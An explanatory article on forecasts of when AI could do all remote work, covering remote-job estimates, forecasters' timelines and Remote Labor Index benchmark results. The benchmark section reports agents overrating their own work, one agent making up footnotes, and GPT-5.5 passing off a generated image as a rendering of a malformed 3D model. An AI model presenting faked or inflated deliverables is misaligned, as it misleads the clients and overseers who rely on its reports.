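# When AI could replace remote workers, and what that would do to economic growth

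## What would it mean for AI to replace a remote worker?

Remote work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection, even if they now do it in an office. It includes bookkeeping, programming and translation, but not nursing or bricklaying. AI has advanced much faster at handling text, code and images than at moving through the physical world, so it may take over remote jobs well before manual ones. Some forecasters think that AI systems will be able to do any remote job by the early 2030s, and a few think this could happen as early as 2027. Estimates of the effect on the economy range from about one per cent of extra output to more than ten times today's output.

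That spread comes partly from real disagreement about technology and economics, and partly from people meaning different things by "AI replacing remote workers." Some mean that a capable system exists in a laboratory, while others mean that companies have let their staff go, and the two could happen years apart.

### How much work is remote

The best-known estimate dates from the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that draws on surveys about what people do in their jobs. They excluded every occupation whose survey answers clearly ruled out working from home, such as daily work outdoors or a heavy reliance on operating vehicles. The remaining occupations account for 37 per cent of US jobs and, because they pay better than the rest, 46 per cent of wages.

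The two economists called their figure an upper bound because they ignored traits that would make working from home difficult but not impossible. Their count includes 98 per cent of the country's 8.8 million teachers, who account for about six of the 37 percentage points. When they judged each occupation by hand instead, they found that 32 per cent of jobs could be done from home, and that these jobs accounted for 42 per cent of wages. The share of such jobs is lower in poorer countries. It is under 25 per cent in Mexico and Turkey and above 40 per cent in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

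Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, examined which work might soon be taken over by AI agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer and carry out a chain of steps towards a goal. Barnett had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label every task in the same database as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4o labelled about 34 per cent of tasks as remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13 per cent of occupations, and the top three were all remote in only 18 per cent.

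The 34 per cent and 37 per cent figures are similar only by coincidence, since the first is a share of tasks and the second a share of jobs. A nurse who writes up notes at a screen and then changes a dressing adds to the remote share of tasks but not to the remote share of jobs. The gap between 37 per cent of jobs and 13 per cent of occupations is harder to explain. Part of it may arise because Dingel and Neiman weighted each occupation by the number of people in it. Barnett's explanation is that the pandemic changed what people would accept as an adequate way of doing a job. In April 2020, people accepted lessons and medical consultations over video because they often couldn't get them any other way.

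Older figures that Dingel and Neiman cite fit this explanation. In 2018 less than a quarter of full-time US workers did any work at home on an average day, and the median worker in one survey said 6 per cent of their job could feasibly be done from home. In the first week of April 2020, nearly half the respondents to an online survey said they were working from home.

If AI could do every remote task and nothing else, many jobs would lose some of their tasks, but few would lose all of them. Barnett's 34 per cent figure is the better guide to the effect on output, and Barnett used it in a calculation in which the US economy at least doubles. The 13 per cent figure is closer to the share of occupations that could disappear, although it relies on labels from an old model and doesn't account for how many people each occupation employs.

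### The drop-in remote worker

Most of these forecasts concern the kind of system that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called a drop-in remote worker. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compared the chatbots of the day to a smart new hire five minutes after arrival, who could do much of the job but knows nothing about the company. To become a drop-in remote worker, a model would have to absorb the company's documents, message history and code, as a new hire does over the first month. It would also have to stay with one project for weeks, planning and correcting its own errors, whereas the models of 2024 lost track after the equivalent of a few minutes' thought. And it would have to use a computer as employees do, joining video calls, writing to colleagues and working in the company's ordinary software.

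A "drop-in" AI worker is one that would fit the post a person leaves, without the company having to rebuild its procedures. Earlier AI tools benefit a company only after it has rebuilt its procedures around them. Aschenbrenner expected drop-in workers by 2027 and thought they could automate essentially every job that people can do remotely, though he allowed that regulation or social choice could slow their use in fields like medicine and law.

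An AI agent with every ability on Aschenbrenner's list may still get less help from colleagues than a person would. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in August 2026 that many OpenAI staff connect ChatGPT to the company's messaging system (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said their colleagues dislike getting requests for help from a coworker's AI, even for work they would gladly do if the coworker asked.

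### Four events that share a name

An accountant who keeps the books of a mid-sized firm makes a fair test case, since Dingel and Neiman's method classes 88 per cent of jobs in business and financial operations as possible from home. "AI replaces the accountant" could refer to any of these:

1. AI does many of the tasks within the job. Software matches payments to invoices and drafts the monthly report, while the accountant checks the results, chases a sales manager for missing receipts and decides how to treat an unusual contract.

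2. AI can do the whole job. After the briefing that a new hire would get, an agent closes the books month after month, chases the receipts itself and recognises when a case has no precedent and it ought to ask. The firm's project manager may still be safe, because steering a late project among people who disagree takes other abilities.

3. AI can do virtually all remote work. The project manager's job is now within reach too, along with those of the programmers and the copywriters. An accountant who loses the post can no longer retrain for some other screen-based job that AI is unable to do.

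4. Employers have actually replaced the workers. The firm has abolished the post, and so have most firms like it.

A capability date is the date at which AI could do the work, for one job or for all remote jobs. Employers may start using AI in place of people at a different date. For example, in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave a 65 per cent chance that someone would build Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker by the end of 2027. They would count it even if a company used it only internally, so their forecast could come true without any change to accountants' jobs.

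The events on the list may not happen in that order. Jobs can disappear before AI can do any whole job, since a firm with five accountants might manage with three once software handles the routine tasks. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) gives the example of four cashiers replaced by four self-service checkouts and one attendant. AI can also become able to do whole jobs before those jobs disappear. Tawil divides the case for mass job loss into premises about AI's capability, its rapid adoption and a shortage of new jobs, and a person can accept the first while rejecting the other two. In the short term, even an employer with a workforce of AI agents would want people to direct the agents and check their work.

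AI could take over a large share of today's work without putting the same share of workers out of a job. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That much unemployment would be a disaster by the standards of any modern labour market. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argues in the talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan does expect the jobs of the future to be radically different, so the claim is mainly that the change won't be sudden.

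### Ability at what price?

An AI that can do an accountant's job won't replace the accountant if it costs ten times the accountant's wage. The cost of using the AI includes both running the model and paying someone to check its output and fix its failures.

Suppose a piece of work costs *w* when a person does it. An AI attempt costs *c*, checking the attempt costs *h*, and the attempt is good enough to use with probability *p*. If a person redoes the failures, the average cost of using AI is *c* + *h* + (1 − *p*)*w*. That is less than *w* only when

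*c* + *h* < *p* × *w*.

Suppose a month-end closing of the books costs $1,000 in an accountant's time, an AI attempt costs $100, and a careful check of that attempt costs $300. If the attempt is unusable, the accountant does the work after all. When six in ten attempts are usable, the firm pays $800 on average and saves money. When only three in ten are usable, it pays $1,100, which is more than using the accountant from the start. If each attempt cost $10,000, the AI would be more expensive than the accountant even if every attempt were usable.

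Checking an AI's work can remain expensive even when the AI is very good. Tawil notes that a person may still have to review everything a model produces, even if it is right 99 per cent of the time, because nobody knows in advance where the mistakes are. A high wage makes AI worth trying sooner, as with top lawyers, who often bill more than $1,000 an hour.

Many forecasts leave out what the AI would cost to run. Ren and Khoja set a limit of $100,000 in computing costs per paper in their forecast of AI that writes first-rate number theory papers, but they set no limit for the drop-in worker. When a forecast leaves out cost, its date is best read as the earliest at which replacing workers could begin to make economic sense.

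### Three milestones: AC, SAR and TED-AI

Much of the current debate uses terms from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group's early milestones concern work inside AI companies, and later ones extend to work elsewhere.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), as the point at which a company trying to build general AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could have that preference and still find it worthwhile to employ engineers alongside AI. The group's earlier definition, in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), was stronger because it required an AC to be able to replace a project's entire coding staff. Both definitions cover only one remote occupation, at the companies that know best how to use AI.

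A Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, can also choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results, skills that the group calls research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A SAR need not be able to do the accountant's job, but a company could set it to work on building AI that can.

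Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, would match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Lifland and colleagues describe it as able to automate all white-collar work, which makes it the nearest of these milestones to "AI can do virtually all remote work". The match is loose because most employers do not need a top expert. AI with the skill of an ordinary competent professional in every remote job would be enough to threaten those jobs, and it could arrive earlier. The group's dates for TED-AI also deserve less trust than its dates for the AC, because its model mainly tracks how well AI does AI research, and the group calls the step from there to general ability very rough.

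### How to read a forecast

Forecasting when AI could replace remote workers requires first defining what would count as replacing them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026) that people who discuss timelines often mean different events, from the arrival of a system with particular abilities to some impact on the physical world. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also varied greatly depending on whether respondents gave the probability of an event by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

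A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It leaves half of the probability for later, and that half can stretch a long way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the AC in August 2026:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
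| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The dates in the first column span less than five months, the medians about two years, and the dates in the last column about forty years. So the three nearly agreed on how soon the AC could plausibly come, and disagreed mostly about how long it might take if progress were slow. A headline that reported Lifland's view as "AI will automate coding in 2030" would omit the one-in-ten chance that it happens after October 2070.

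Other forecasters give the probability that a drop-in worker will arrive by a fixed date. Ren and Khoja's 65 per cent by the end of 2027 implies a somewhat earlier median. It also leaves a 35 per cent chance of no drop-in worker by then, so its absence in January 2028 would be evidence against their forecast but wouldn't prove it unreasonable. None of these percentages is a measured frequency. In December 2025, for example, Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for the AC, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 by judgement to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

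Many forecasts also depend on a condition that people tend to leave out when they repeat them. The August dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of TED-AI before 2028, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To get an unconditional probability, a reader also has to judge whether politics or company behaviour will slow development. For example, if the probability is 50 per cent without a slowdown and 10 per cent with one, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10, or 38 per cent. Lifland and colleagues hope the condition will not hold, since they are calling for a pause in frontier AI development.

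## What dates do forecasters give?

Published forecasts for the automation of remote work range from 2027 to 2040, but few are for exactly that event. Some forecasters predict when AI could run an AI company's research, and others predict when AI will beat every human expert. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has predicted when AI could do three tasks from his own job.

### Forecasts for 2030 or earlier

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, recently moved his forecast to the early end of the range. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In an older interview on the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60 per cent chance of artificial general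 intelligence (AGI) by 2040.

AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter, which it can test by experiment. He therefore thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. So much progress would then happen in a single year that AI would soon reach expert level in every other field.

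Some people inside AI companies give similar dates. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, expects broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027. The People Matters headline about his forecast, *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*, went further than Lin did. His date was for the AI's abilities, and he expected job losses to come in stages, with displaced workers at first finding other occupations. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said early in 2026 that AI would reach human level at most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by about the middle of 2027. AI could reach that level while most professional jobs still included some task it couldn't do.

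Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given roughly the same date for more than a decade. He thinks there is a 50% chance that by 2028 we will have what he now calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. This standard is lower than Patel's and closer to what most remote jobs require.

### Forecasts for the 2030s and after

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives later dates and defines his milestones more carefully. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), his median for "AI R&D parity" was early 2031. At parity, the leading AI company would be better off firing all its researchers and programmers than going back to the AI of 2020. The milestone closest to automating all remote work is TED-AI, which must be AI that a company would hire ahead of the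 top human expert in any important field of research. His median for TED-AI was about three and a half years after parity, in 2034.

The gap between those medians is longer than the wait Greenblatt expects. If AI R&D parity arrives before 2035, he thinks TED-AI would probably follow in about 1.75 years. The two figures are consistent because each step might take a very long time. Suppose two steps each take one year with 60 per cent probability and ten years otherwise. The median for each step is one year, but the chance that both are quick is only 36 per cent, so the median for the two together is eleven years.

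Greenblatt also printed slightly earlier medians from Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Cotra's medians were early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in production. Production includes factories, mines and construction sites, so Cotra presumably expects AI to handle most screen-based work by mid-2032.

In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, preferring Eli Lifland's later dates to Daniel Kokotajlo's, so his forecast isn't independent of theirs. He thinks it as likely as not that AI would need ten years or more after AGI arrives to take over even half of knowledge work.

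Ho's forecasts are for much smaller events. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), published in February, he tried out the agents of the day on three tasks and estimated when AI would do each well enough for him to use the result:

- Rebuilding the interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters had a 50 per cent chance by late 2027. The first attempt produced a working page with wrong numbers.
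- Moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours, had a 50 per cent chance by mid-2028. One agent managed to copy the text but made up the footnotes.
- Writing a publishable article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments from colleagues, had a 50 per cent chance by late 2028 or early 2029.

Ho thinks AI will be able to do large parts of his current work by about 2029, but he expects his job to last "a handful more years" after that, which points to the early or middle 2030s. As AI takes over tasks, he expects to move to whatever it still does badly. If a model writes better podcast questions than he does, for example, asking good follow-ups during the recording becomes the skill that matters.

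Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the latest date of the group, with a median of 2040 for full automation. The source is *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a late-November discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo.

| Forecaster | When stated | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | Early 2026 | AI at human level on most professional tasks | Within 12 to 18 months |
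| Lin | 2026 | Broadly superhuman AI | About the end of 2027 |
| Legg | December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ho | February 2026 | Three tasks from his own job | 50% by late 2027, mid-2028 and about the start of 2029 |
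| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Cotra | By April 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 |
| Cotra | By April 2026 | Parity in production, including physical industry | Median mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | AI R&D parity | Median early 2031 |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | TED-AI | Median about 2034 |
| Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
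| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Three medians fall in the early 2030s, all from Cotra and Greenblatt, and two of them concern AI research at a leading company. For remote work as a whole, Greenblatt and Alexander both point to about 2034. Cotra and Greenblatt gave their figures before METR estimated in a November report that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. After reading the report, Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and thinks some people are overreacting.

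### How much the wording matters

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Taken together, the researchers gave even odds that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Their date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Yet the researchers' date for occupations was 69 years later than their date for tasks. Perhaps "task" made them think of something short and well defined, and "occupation" of a person with clients, colleagues and responsibilities. Because the two dates conflict, neither is a reliable measure of what AI researchers believed in 2023. They are even less reliable for what researchers believe now, since the 2047 date for tasks was 13 years earlier than the answer to the same question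 a year before.

### The 2023 debate

In *AI Timelines* (2023), Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil each gave a median estimate for when 99 per cent of the jobs that were then fully remote would be automatable. At the time, Cotra was at the funder Open Philanthropy, Kokotajlo at OpenAI and Erdil at Epoch AI. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the problem.

| Forecaster | Median in 2023 | Year implied | Closest forecast in 2026 |
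|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 | AI research fully automated, slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 | Parity in AI research in early 2030, in production in mid-2032 |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 | Full automation in 2040 |

Cotra and Kokotajlo both started by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and then when companies will be able to afford that much. This approach treats better algorithms as a reduction in the amount needed. Their forecasts were still nine years apart, but both were far from Erdil's, and in the second half of the debate they argued against him.

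Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier again. In the discussion with Erdil, he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. At the start of 2026, his median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was late 2029. The AI Futures Project moved that median to mid-2028 in its first update of the year, and by August the median was November 2027. Cotra's dates have moved earlier by at least four years, if her production milestone is a fair stand-in for the remote jobs in the original question.

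Erdil's forecast has changed the most. In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, he wrote that progress had been faster than he expected, more so in some respects than in others, and that revenue had particularly impressed him. He cut his median for the complete automation of remote jobs from 40 years to 30. He now gives 2040 for "full automation", which is 14 years away. Since that term suggests manual work as well, his date for remote work alone should be no later. In three years his forecast has therefore come forward by at least 23 years, and the gap between him and Kokotajlo has shrunk from 36 years to about 13.

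### Why some expect a longer wait

Most of the remaining disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo is about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, an AI company has a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI finds ways to get more out of both, which produces still better AI, and this loop runs for a long time before it stops. The company might then make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to put much confidence in this, and in his conversation with Patel he gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years.

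Kokotajlo replied that companies are already close to automating the whole research process. Once they do, he expects AI's remaining weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly, including its need for far more data than a person needs to learn the same thing. He acknowledged some uncertainty about how much progress would accelerate. Past data can't settle the question, because no company has ever had far more research talent than it had the computing power to use. Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his own model and thinks nobody else knows the answer either.

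A related objection from economists is that each improvement in AI is getting more expensive. The economist Noah Smith summarises several writers' versions of this argument in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion). Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September that faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money, and that there was no sign of an acceleration yet.

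METR's November report is the main reply to Naam's last point. METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that part of the conclusion. In a newer article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

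Even very fast progress in AI research might not produce AI that is good at accounting. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson bets that intelligence is mostly a large collection of separate skills rather than a few general ways of learning. If so, a system that is superb at mathematics and code would still need separate development for bookkeeping, project management and every other occupation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a similar distinction in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large AI systems, but thinks this will make experiments much easier to run without making the models dramatically different in kind.

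Patel agrees with part of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says it is "totally wrong" to think that a model like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities. His forecast depends on automated researchers finding a way to supply those abilities. If Hanson is right, the automated researchers would also have to work through a long list of occupations quickly.

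In Greenblatt's own trials, how much AI got done depended on the kind of work. He gave an AI system two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour, where it could write tests and use them to keep correcting its work. It completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. On a hard AI research task that was also easy to check but required good ideas, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. Greenblatt adds that most research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or good judgement. This counts against Patel's comparison with mathematics. But Greenblatt also thinks very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could speed up research a great deal.

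### How earlier forecasts turned out

The dates in the large forecasts haven't arrived yet, so forecasters can only be judged on smaller predictions. Kokotajlo's best-known one is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of AI that he published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called it basically reasonable as a history of the next four years. Alexander was volunteering on Kokotajlo's next project at the time, so he is not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo had expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

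Kokotajlo has also been too cautious more recently. In August 2026 his model put the chance that AI would speed up progress by as much as Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report for November at less than 4 per cent. Lifland, who ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research institute RAND, was even more cautious.

Greenblatt has also underestimated AI progress. He had expected AI to complete easily checked software tasks about four times as long as those it could complete on METR's standard tests, but by April he thought the ratio was around twenty. According to Mowshowitz, he also expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. One of his more sceptical forecasts can soon be checked. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave about a 6 per cent chance that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027,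 as Anthropic had predicted.

Cotra has published the most detailed scorecard. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By February METR's estimate for the best model was already about 12 hours, though with a very wide margin of error, and Cotra raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Ho's forecasts now look cautious too, because his website forecast assumed tasks of roughly one day by December.

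In January, Cotra had also given AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance of doing each of five harder ones. When she checked these forecasts in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was far ahead, with several systems scoring full marks at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad.

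AI agents had done less well on the two tasks closest to ordinary office work. Cotra couldn't tell whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, the budget and the dietary restrictions. Agents clearly still couldn't organise a wedding for 100, which she blamed on their poor reliability and judgement. She also noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work.

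## How much remote work can AI do now?

In November 2026, the best AI model matched the professionals originally paid for the work on about two-fifths of a set of real freelance projects. The same month, Epoch AI tried six models on everyday tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Both tests use work that somebody needed done, so they are closer to a job than the exam questions and programming puzzles on which AI companies usually report scores.

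### Freelance projects that clients paid for

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from work that freelancers had already done (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They bought old work samples, mostly from experienced people on the freelancing site Upwork, and cut 550 submissions down to 240 projects. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's finished work. An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work itself.

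The projects are large by the standards of AI tests. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one client who wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, all made using only photographs. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. Another client wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments, which took 30 hours. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

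The index covers 23 of the 64 fields of work that Upwork lists. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs physical labour or conversation with other people. They also left out work that takes a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that is hard to display in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The remaining projects include some administration and data analysis, but are heavily weighted towards producing things a person can look at or listen to, like product designs, floor plans and videos. Much of a firm's ordinary office work is missing or thinly covered.

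Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. Three evaluators vote on each project, and they agree about 94 per cent of the time. They judge each piece of work as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues first tried using a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

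### From 6 projects to 99

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or six projects out of 240. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 now holds the record at 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and a Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), which reports the leaderboard of 10 November.

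| Model | Published by | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | November 2026 | 17.1% | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
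| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5's final score is 15.8 per cent, but some articles still give the initial figure of 16.1 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could score only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The initial figure corresponds to 35 successes out of 218 and the final one to 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 apparently completed three of the remaining 22 projects.

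The index has no published margin of error. By the usual formula for a sample of 240, Fable 5.2's score could easily have come out six percentage points higher or lower on a different set of similar projects. That margin is small compared with the rise since July, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are only one project apart, which is too small a difference to show which is better.

The kind of work in the index may partly explain Fable 5.2's odd lead over every other model. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects, building 3D worlds and making animations, which is much of what the index's clients asked for. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 met 66.1 per cent of the marking criteria, only slightly more than the 61.5 per cent for Fable 5.1. But better visual skills can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5.2 also scored 51.4 per cent on AutomationBench,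 which tests business workflows, up from 31.4 per cent for Fable 5.1.

### How much came from a better test setup?

The early agents worked under tight limits. Each had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and Brand and Burnham report that they also had only one hour and very little relevant software. By July 2026 the conditions were far more generous:

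- An agent had up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor if it needed one.
- It worked on a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs installed, which it could operate by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing.
- The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.
- A second agent, the critic, opened the finished files and checked them against the brief as a demanding client might. The first agent then revised its work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out.

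The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. It reports that the critic improves results but doesn't say by how much, and its July results don't include the 2025 agents in the new setup. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent came from better models and how much from the new setup.

Other scores help to separate the effect of better conditions from that of better models. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first agents but still completed under 4 per cent of projects. GPT-5.5, tested in July with the critic and the full desktop, reached 6.3 per cent. The agents of October 2025 were weaker than GPT-5.5, so they would probably have scored no higher in the same conditions. Better conditions might therefore have doubled the first score, but most of the rise up to July must have come from the models.

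The setup may still hold AI back by limiting which software it can use. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so an agent has to use free substitutes that many professionals would avoid.

### Why people still have to judge the work

Early agents mostly failed in ways that anyone would notice. Scale Labs put 46 per cent of the failures down to poor quality, including work that looked childish, and 36 per cent to incomplete work, such as videos that stopped too soon. Some agents delivered empty or corrupt files. In others' work, a house changed shape from one view to the next. (The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.)

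By July some of the failures were harder to spot. One client had asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was a misshapen block without textures. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but its prongs were crudely rounded when viewed up close. The Center for AI Safety published three of Fable 5's projects as examples and judged that a client would not have accepted any of them as finished.

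Paying people to inspect all this is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to build an automated judge. This was an AI agent that opened both pieces of work in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted it until its overall verdict on four older models matched the human one, at about 3 per cent. They then tried it on two newer models:

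| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost exactly as people did, but it overstated GPT-5.5's success nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's more than twofold. The Center for AI Safety attributes this to agents' lack of skill with professional software, which they need for judging projects as well as doing them. An agent that can't navigate a 3D program, for example, won't discover that the 3D model behind a nice picture is badly built. If this explanation is right, any test of complicated work that relies on an AI judge may overstate the newest models' success the most, because their mistakes are the least obvious.

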